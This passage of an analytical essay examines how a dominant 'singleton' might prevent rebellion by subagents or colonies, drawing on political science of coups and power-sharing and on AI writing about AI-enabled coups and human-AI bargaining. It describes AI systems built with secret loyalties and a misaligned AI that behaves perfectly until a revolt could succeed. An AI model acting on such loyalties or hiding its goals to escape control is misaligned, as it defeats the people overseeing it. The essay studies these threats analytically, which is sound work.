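In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls the original a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often not for precise forecasts. It assumes that the danger comes from an outside enemy. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer model in which the deputy might seize power. In that model, a very weak ruler may have no deputy at all, like Idi Amin in Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers in the model choose deputies of middling ability, and only a very capable ruler can rely on a very capable deputy,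 as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey.

Both models imply that the rulers who most need help must give up the most to protect themselves. A dictator who faces many plots has more use for a minister who can spot them, but is less able to trust one.

### Is a strong army always a danger?

The guardianship dilemma is the idea that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. If this is right, a ruler who faces a dangerous enemy has to choose between defeat and a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual reasoning leaves out the fact that generals who overthrow the government still have to deal with its enemies.

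Suppose an army of strength 10 faces an outside enemy of strength t and wins with probability 10/(10 + t). If the generals stay loyal and the army wins, they get a payoff of 4. If they attempt a coup, they have a 50% chance of taking over the government, and they get a payoff of 10 if they then defeat the enemy. But fighting the government halves the army's strength, so their chance of defeating the enemy falls to 5/(5 + t). They get nothing if they lose either fight.

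| Enemy's strength | Expected payoff from loyalty | Expected payoff from a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

These numbers are also invented to illustrate the logic. Without an enemy, the generals prefer a coup. Once the enemy has more than about a third of the army's strength, they do better by staying loyal, because the losses from a coup would be too great. The ruler can therefore safely build a stronger army when the threat is serious.

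But the ruler may misjudge the threat. Suppose the ruler thinks the enemy's strength is 10 and builds an army to match. If the generals have better intelligence and know the enemy's strength is really 2, they will attempt a coup. According to Sudduth, McMahon and Slantchev think this uncertainty endangers rulers more than the threat itself does.

Some evidence supports the argument. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. But Bell and Sudduth, using global data from 1950 to 2011, found that coup attempts were more common during civil wars, especially when the rebels were strong, though less likely to succeed. Officers who expect the government to lose may prefer a risky coup to waiting for defeat.

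Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can betray a ruler by doing nothing. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so its officers may see no reason to fight a popular uprising. They would have a much better reason to fight a foreign conqueror or a rebel movement that planned to destroy the army.

McMahon and Slantchev's result offers a singleton little comfort. By definition, no outsider can threaten its supremacy, so its guards would have little to fear after a successful coup. The singleton could keep fewer guards, but they would still need the strength to defeat rebellious colonies. A colony strong enough to make the guards hesitate to stage a coup would also be a serious danger to the singleton.

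### Sharing power instead

A ruler can also give potential rebels some of what they want. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for example, followed riots and widespread fear of revolution, and raised the number of voters from about 500,000 to 800,000.

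Keeping power and promising the poor more money would have been simpler for the rich. But the poor can organise a revolution only occasionally, perhaps during a recession or after a war, and once the danger has passed, the rich have no reason to keep the promise. The vote is harder to take back because it gives the poor some power over later decisions.

Suppose the poor can revolt in a fraction q of all years. A revolution would give them 4 a year from then on, which is worth 40 now if a payment next year is worth 90% as much as the same payment today. The rich could instead pay the poor up to 10 in each year when the poor can revolt, and nothing in other years. In a year when they can revolt, the poor would value that arrangement at no more than 10 × (1 + 9q).

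The payments are worth at least 40 only if q is at least one third. If opportunities to revolt are rarer than that, the poor do better by revolting now, even though the rich are offering as much as they can. If the vote would bring the poor 5 a year, it is worth 50 to them, which is enough to prevent the revolution. So a rare threat can force the rich to share power when a frequent one would not. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may help explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced welfare programmes well before it became a full democracy.

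Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain the same reforms differently in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argue that many members of the British elite wanted a wider vote for their own benefit, because it would push politicians to spend money on public services instead of favours to a few. The elite could have been moved by both this self-interest and fear of revolt, but a singleton would have the self-interested motive even if nobody could threaten it.

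Promises to an army raise the same difficulty. A government that needs soldiers to win a civil war may want to dismiss many of them afterwards, and the soldiers know this. In another model by Acemoglu and colleagues, which Sudduth summarises, a ruler can reassure the soldiers by building an army too large to cut later. A medium-sized army is more dangerous, because it is strong enough to attempt a coup but not strong enough to be sure of keeping its benefits. Milan Svolik points out that officers may also launch a coup if they wrongly believe the government is breaking its word.

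Trust sometimes develops anyway. Regimes that came to power through rebellion tend to last a very long time. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine attribute this to the long, intense fighting before victory, which forced rebel leaders to give their commanders real authority. The commanders could then believe later promises to share power. An established ruler would find it hard to build trust this way.

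A singleton facing a restless colony would have the same choice. It could promise lower taxes, but the colonists would know that it might raise them again once its fleet arrived. It could let the colony keep a fleet of its own, which would be more convincing but would make a later revolt more dangerous. Any bargain between humans and AIs would depend on similar guarantees.

### What changes if nobody can refuse an order?

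Every ruler in these studies depended on people who could refuse orders, as soldiers can when told to fire on a crowd. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might seize or hold power without much human help.

The essay describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or the head of an AI company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government or army later uses. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military computers. To prevent this, the essay recommends rules against using AI for coups, checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most powerful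 systems.

If such systems were reliably loyal, a ruler could avoid many of the sacrifices that human rulers have made to prevent revolt. Saddam restricted training and communication because his officers might have used them to plot. A ruler with loyal AI commanders could let them communicate freely, give them the best weapons and send them far from the capital. Such a ruler would not need rival armies or mediocre ministers either. In the model of the vizier, a competent minister switches sides because he gains by it, but an AI whose only goals were the ruler's would gain nothing from switching.

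These savings depend on the AI's goals being right, which current methods cannot guarantee. An AI with slightly different goals would be in much the same position as the competent minister. The more capable it was, the better it could judge when a rebellion would succeed, and it might behave perfectly until then. A ruler who suspected this would have reason to use less capable AIs, restrict what they knew or set them to watch each other, and many of the old drawbacks would return.

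Even with perfect loyalty, the ruler would still have to pay for weapons and surveillance, and a distant commander would have to act on old information. The ruler's own mistakes might also do more damage, because a perfectly obedient army would carry out disastrous orders that an officer might otherwise have refused.

The biggest change might be for everyone else. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share power only because the poor can threaten them. If no revolt could succeed, that reason would be gone. Ordinary soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a problem for a ruler, but it protects the population. A singleton would gain from removing that ability, but whether this was good from an impartial view would depend on how good the singleton was.

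The transition could be especially dangerous because officers who saw machines replacing them would have a strong reason to act while they still commanded troops. De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely after a ruler creates a new counterweight. This may point to the same danger, although she could not prove that the counterweights caused the attempts.

The historical sample may also understate the danger of a weak army. Most of the statistics come from the second half of the twentieth century, when states rarely conquered and annexed each other. Saddam lost the Gulf War but stayed in power because the coalition did not try to take Baghdad. In earlier centuries, neighbours absorbed many states that could not defend themselves, and those states are missing from the data. A singleton that met a hostile alien civilisation might be in the same position as those states.

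## When is protection against rebellion worth its price?

Human rulers gave up military strength and good advice to protect themselves from their own soldiers. A singleton might have to give up much more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a rebellion is, how much it would destroy, and how much the singleton would have to give up to protect itself.

### What protection costs

A singleton can control its subagents by limiting what they learn and do, but this makes them worse at their jobs. Bostrom adds that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, whose inefficiency might outweigh the gains from coordination. He also thinks that a completely static society, which might be the only way to rule out dangerous changes, would be undesirable in itself. A singleton that valued a varied, growing civilisation would end that variety and growth if it froze society to protect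 them.

Delay loses little by comparison. The expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, but Ord puts the loss at only about one part in five billion every year. At that rate, waiting a million years loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 50 million years loses 1%. A singleton that made its subagents permanently 1% less productive would lose about as much as one that waited 50 million years before sending anyone out.

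However, a civilisation on one planet might die while it waits. If the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse is one in 10,000 per century, the risk over a 10,000-year wait is 1%. That is about 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost in the same period. A few settlements near home would reduce the risk, but each could also rebel.

A singleton would lose far more by never founding colonies than by founding them late. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a singleton that wanted as many happy people or solar panels as possible would give up almost everything by staying at one star. It would lose very little if it only wanted a safe home planet.

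The burden of surveillance falls mainly on the people being watched. Suppose that watching everyone takes 1% of all resources and makes every life 10% worse. A machine built only to make solar panels loses 1% of what it could have produced, while someone who cares about how well people live loses about 11% of what they value, because 0.99 × 0.9 is 0.891.

Protection can also weaken a singleton against outsiders. It might have a less capable army, fewer star systems or slower industry than a civilisation that took more risks. This weakness doesn't matter if there are no outsiders.

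### A rule for how much to spend

Suppose a future in which the singleton keeps control and spends nothing on protection has a value of 1. Let

- c be the share of value that protection costs,
- p₀ be the chance of losing control without protection,
- p₁ be the chance of losing control with it, and
- s be the fraction of value that survives a loss of control.

Without protection, the expected value is 1 − p₀(1 − s). With protection, it is (1 − c)(1 − p₁(1 − s)). Protection is worthwhile if the second number is larger, which means that

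c < (p₀ − p₁)(1 − s) / (1 − p₁(1 − s)).

Suppose protection cuts the chance of losing control from 20% to 2%, and a tenth of the value would survive a loss. The unprotected future is worth 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.82. The protected one is worth 1 − 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.982, before subtracting what protection uses up. The singleton therefore gains from protection if it uses up less than 1 − 0.82/0.982, or about 16.5%, of the protected future's value. If nine tenths of the value would survive a loss, the two futures are worth 0.98 and 0.998, and the limit falls to about 1.8%.

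These cases differ in how much harm the rebels can do. Nearly all the value survives a revolt if defence is easy and a rogue colony can ruin only itself, but almost none might survive if one colony could trigger vacuum decay. Two people who agree on how likely a revolt is could therefore disagree ninefold about how much to spend on preventing it.

If delay were the only drawback and the singleton were perfectly safe in the meantime, it could wait roughly 800 million years in the first case and 90 million in the second.

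The singleton should apply the rule to each measure separately. Suppose a tenth of the value survives a loss. One measure cuts the risk from 20% to 5% and uses up 3% of the value, and a second cuts it from 5% to 2% and uses up another 4%. Together they use up about 7%, well below the 16.5% limit, so adopting both is better than adopting neither. But the second measure is worth only about 2.7%, less than the 4% it uses up, so the singleton should adopt only the first.

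Those who face the same risks can reach different conclusions if they must give up different amounts for protection. If half the value would survive a loss of control, protection is worth giving up to 9.1% of that value. Surveillance that takes 1% from the solar-panel machine is then worthwhile for the machine, but it takes more from its subjects than the protection is worth to them, even if they would lose just as much in a revolt.

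The rule relies on probabilities that nobody can measure. It also treats a 10% chance of losing everything as no worse than certainly losing a tenth, so a very cautious singleton would give up more for protection. Protection sometimes provokes revolt, as creating new rival forces may have done in the coup data, and protection that raises the risk of revolt is not worth having even if it uses no resources.

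### Outside enemies and better successors

Suppose defeat by outsiders would leave nothing of value, and its probability is independent of the risk of rebellion. Protection against rebellion is then worth much less if it raises the chance of such a defeat from 5% to 15%. The table again assumes that protection cuts the risk of losing control from 20% to 2%.

| Value that survives a rebellion | Most that protection is worth | If it also makes outside defeat likelier |
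|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 8.8% |
| A tenth | 16.5% | 6.7% |
| Half | 9.1% | Harmful even if free |
| Nine tenths | 1.8% | Harmful even if free |

If a tenth of the value survives a rebellion, protection that uses no resources stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of outside defeat from 5% to about 21%. If nine tenths survive, it stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches 6.7%. A singleton that expects mild rebellions should therefore be very reluctant to weaken its defences against outsiders to prevent them.

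Protection can also have negative value for anyone who would prefer the singleton's successor. In the earlier example, a bad singleton's rule scores 5 from an impartial view, and its successor would score 60. If the singleton has a 20% chance of falling, the expected score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60, or 16. If protection cuts that chance to 2%, the expected score falls to 6.1, so everyone else should hope that the protection fails, even though the singleton might gladly spend a sixth of its resources on it.

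### Waiting until control is reliable

If delay would lose little, a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable, as Bostrom suggests. But the risk of rebellion might never reach zero, so the singleton would have to decide when it was low enough.

Suppose the chance of losing control starts at 20%, and every thousand years of research halves it. A tenth of the value would survive a loss of control, and each thousand years at home carries a 0.1% chance of extinction. Another thousand years is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss of value by more than 0.1%. The singleton should therefore launch after about 7,000 years, when the chance of losing control is about 0.16%. If waiting carried no risk of extinction and lost only galaxies, it should wait about 19,000 years. Both waits are far shorter than the millions of years that the slow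 loss of galaxies seems to allow, because most of the benefit of research comes early.

A singleton might also find ways to let its subagents change safely. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent that wants to upgrade itself first gives trusted overseers the power to reverse the change. An overseer could be a copy of the agent's earlier self. Such pacts would leave subagents more adaptable than a ban on learning would. But the overseers would have to notice a harmful change before the upgraded agent became strong enough to stop them from reversing it, which would be difficult from another star.

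Waiting to expand makes most sense for a singleton that is safe at home, expects its methods to keep improving, and has no reason to think anyone else will claim the galaxies first. Waiting does not protect it against rebels at home, and if its own officials are the main danger, keeping everyone in one place might even make a coup easier.

### Banning colonies

Hanson predicts in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a future world government may be tempted to ban interstellar colonisation beyond some manageable limit. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, and people already want governments to deal with overpopulation, economic competition and changing values. Independent colonies could undo that work by growing, competing and changing freely. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

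The government could try to keep its colonies under tight control instead, but distance would make this very hard. Hanson points out that one group of descendants that escaped and kept expanding could cancel out every success elsewhere. Such an escape becomes more likely as colonies multiply, spread out and acquire better technology.

A ban would put the civilisation at a great disadvantage if it met aliens who had never stopped expanding. Hanson is confident that such aliens exist, because humanity appeared so early in the universe's history, and thinks we will meet them in roughly a billion years if we last that long. He suspects that a government would give such a distant danger little weight, or stress the lack of solid proof for it.

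A ban on leaving the solar system also has to work every time. One reader of Hanson's post noted that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. Suppose one group tries to leave each century, and the government stops 99.99% of attempts. The chance that nobody escapes in a million years is only 37%. Those who escaped would probably be the people who most wanted to expand, and they would find the galaxy empty.

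For a singleton that values resources in proportion to their amount, a permanent ban on colonies is almost never worthwhile. The ban gives up nearly everything, and even perfect protection is worth at most p₀(1 − s), so the ban makes sense only if a disaster is otherwise nearly certain and would destroy nearly everything. It suits a singleton that needs only one star, considers colonies very dangerous and doubts that it will ever meet aliens.

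### Bringing resources home

*Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes how a government that wants resources from other star systems but no colonies there could send machines to mine them and ship the proceeds home. The machines might copy themselves to reach more stars. There would be no colonists to declare independence and no separate civilisations that might go to war.

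The shipments would either be slow or use a lot of energy. Hydrogen, for example, is a useful cargo because it can release energy through nuclear fusion. Launching it at 0.1% of the speed of light takes less than 0.01% of the energy it could later release, but the trip takes 1,000 years per light year. At 10% of the speed of light, the launch takes about 70% of that energy, and braking takes additional energy.

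The expansion of space also limits how far the machines could go. A probe that has to return can travel only half as far as one on a one-way trip at the same speed, so it can reach only an eighth of the volume. A singleton that relied on harvesting would therefore give up at least seven eighths of the galaxies it could have settled.

The plan has two more drawbacks, according to the essay. Mining equipment could probably not defend itself as well as an established settlement. A government should also choose this plan only if it expects to still exist when the cargo arrives. Cargo sent from 1,000 light years away at the slower speed would take a million years to arrive.

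Harvesting appeals most to a government that wants power for itself, because such a government gains no power from resources that someone else governs. A government that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would have more reason to send settlers who shared its aim, since they could use the resources where they are. It might still prefer harvesting if it feared that the settlers' values would change. When a reader suggested that future governments might be able to lock in values, the essay's author agreed that this would make settlement more attractive.

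But the machines might not be much safer than settlers. A machine that can adapt to an unfamiliar star, repair itself and make copies already has much of what it would need to found a colony. If harvesting required a highly capable AI, the machines might also rebel, as colonial governors might. Harvesting is therefore a better choice if fairly simple machines can do the work.

### Settling fewer places

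Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that people should stay close to Earth, at least for now. He wants to protect humanity, not a ruler's power. According to *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022), Deudney supports space science, asteroid defence and satellites that monitor arms control and environmental agreements. But he opposes colonies, asteroid mining and large structures in space, because he doubts that humans can build institutions strong enough to govern them.

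Deudney fears that colonies might fight each other or Earth, and that settlers might evolve into beings with little in common with us. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* adds that Earth could not stop a distant colony from building an unfriendly AI.

Colonies could also make Earth less free. A world government without outside enemies would not need to prepare for war, but one with armed colonies nearby might become a dictatorship to defend itself. If Deudney is right, staying on one planet could reduce the need for some other forms of protection. This works only if few people want to leave, because a government that had to stop determined emigrants would need more surveillance.

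According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Deudney concludes that humanity should not settle space at all, or not for several centuries. Deudney told Crawford that he meant postponement, not permanent confinement. A delay of 500 years would put about one ten-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Crawford objects that humanity might miss its chance to gain a foothold in the solar system.

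In a review of *Dark Skies*, the engineer Kenneth Roy (2020) objects that people will develop AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering on Earth whether or not anyone settles space. Isolated laboratories in space might be safer for such research, since others could destroy them if something dangerous escaped. Roy also imagines a world government modelled on North Korea's. Colonies on Mars or in the asteroid belt might be the only outside check on it, so it would have a strong reason to ban colonies that its subjects had an equally strong reason to want.

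Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, an essay inspired by Deudney's work, concludes that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely. Even if it does, the best number of colonies could still be very large. Suppose again that ten billion systems are available, that each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of going rogue, and that one rogue would ruin everything. If a singleton settles N systems, the expected number that survive is about

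N × e^(−N/1,000,000,000).

Expected resources are highest when the singleton settles one billion systems, which gives it a 37% chance of keeping a tenth of the available systems. A singleton that cared only about expected resources would therefore accept a 63% chance of losing everything. If it wanted to keep that chance below 1%, it would have to stop at about ten million systems, a thousandth of the total. The right limit depends heavily on how much risk the singleton is willing to take, as well as on how dangerous the colonies are.

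### Making colonies members

Crawford agrees that uncontrolled expansion would be dangerous, but would rather govern settlers than keep them at home. Every colony would belong to an interplanetary federation from the time the colony was founded. The federation would keep the peace and guarantee basic rights, while each colony ran its own affairs. It could grow by admitting new members, as the United States grew from 13 states to 50. It could also protect colonists from their own leaders, who might become very powerful in a small habitat where everyone depended on the same life-support system.

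Crawford answers the objection that the solar system is too big for this by comparing how long messages take. In 1787, a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. A radio signal reaches Mars in minutes and Pluto in about five hours, so by this measure the solar system today is smaller than the original United States.

The same comparison counts against a federation of stars, since votes would take years to travel even between neighbouring stars. Hanson notes that distant colonists could not participate as equals without greatly slowing government.

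Membership in a federation does not always satisfy potential rebels, as the American Civil War of 1861–65 shows. Crawford acknowledges the war but cites an argument that the states would have fought many more wars if they had never united. The Union survived because it could defeat the states that tried to leave, and an interplanetary federation might need the same ability.

The founders of a federation give up control over its future. As the colonies grew, their voters could outnumber those on Earth and change the federation's goals. This could be as bad as losing a war for a singleton with fixed goals, but it would be no loss for one whose purpose was to let its inhabitants decide. Federation is therefore most attractive to someone who thinks most rebels want a fair share of power and who plans to settle places close enough to govern together.

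### Giving potential rebels something to lose

A singleton might also make peace more rewarding than revolt. Salib and Goldstein study this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, using a game between humans and AIs whose goals conflict. The AIs are strong enough to be dangerous, but not to win without losses. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack it to try to disempower it permanently.

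| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

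Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes would be small. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The result also depends on how long both sides expect to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If the relationship has a 0.1% chance of ending after each trade, the expected gain from trading is only 3/0.001, or 3,000. The expected gain exceeds 5,000 only if that chance is below 0.06%.

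Trade between stars would also be very slow. If each deal required a message to the nearest star and a reply, 1,667 deals would take about 14,000 years. The two sides could make fewer, larger deals, but a colony would then have more to gain by breaking one.

War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to bargain. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, two equally strong sides would destroy 20% of all resources by fighting. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each can expect 40% of the original total from war. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more than 40%.

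A singleton would be much stronger than a rebel colony. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the resources, fighting would be worth 79.2% of the original total to the singleton and 0.8% to the colony. A peaceful deal could give the colony anything from 0.8% to 20.8%. But if the singleton could win while destroying only 0.1% of the resources, it would have almost no reason to offer more than the colony could expect from fighting. Salib and Goldstein similarly accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humanity with almost no losses and needed nothing from people.

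Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, a singleton would control the courts that enforced its contracts, so a colony could trust the singleton only as long as it valued future trade more than whatever it could seize from the colony.

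Bargaining also makes potential rebels richer, and they might spend the money on weapons. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities secret. Under their proposal, AIs would also lose their economic rights if they used their wealth to become more dangerous to humans. A singleton could similarly offer its colonies secure property and trade in return for inspections and limits on growth. But it would need inspectors it could trust, so bargaining would not completely solve the problem of disloyal subagents.

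Bargaining works best with rebels who want something the singleton can easily give up and who expect to survive long enough to enjoy it. It would not deter someone who wanted to destroy the universe. Suppose that giving the colonies 5% of everything would cut the chance of a revolt from 20% to 2%. The singleton should make this concession if a revolt would destroy 90% of what it values, but if a revolt would destroy only 10%, it would do better to keep the 5% and risk losing the colonies.
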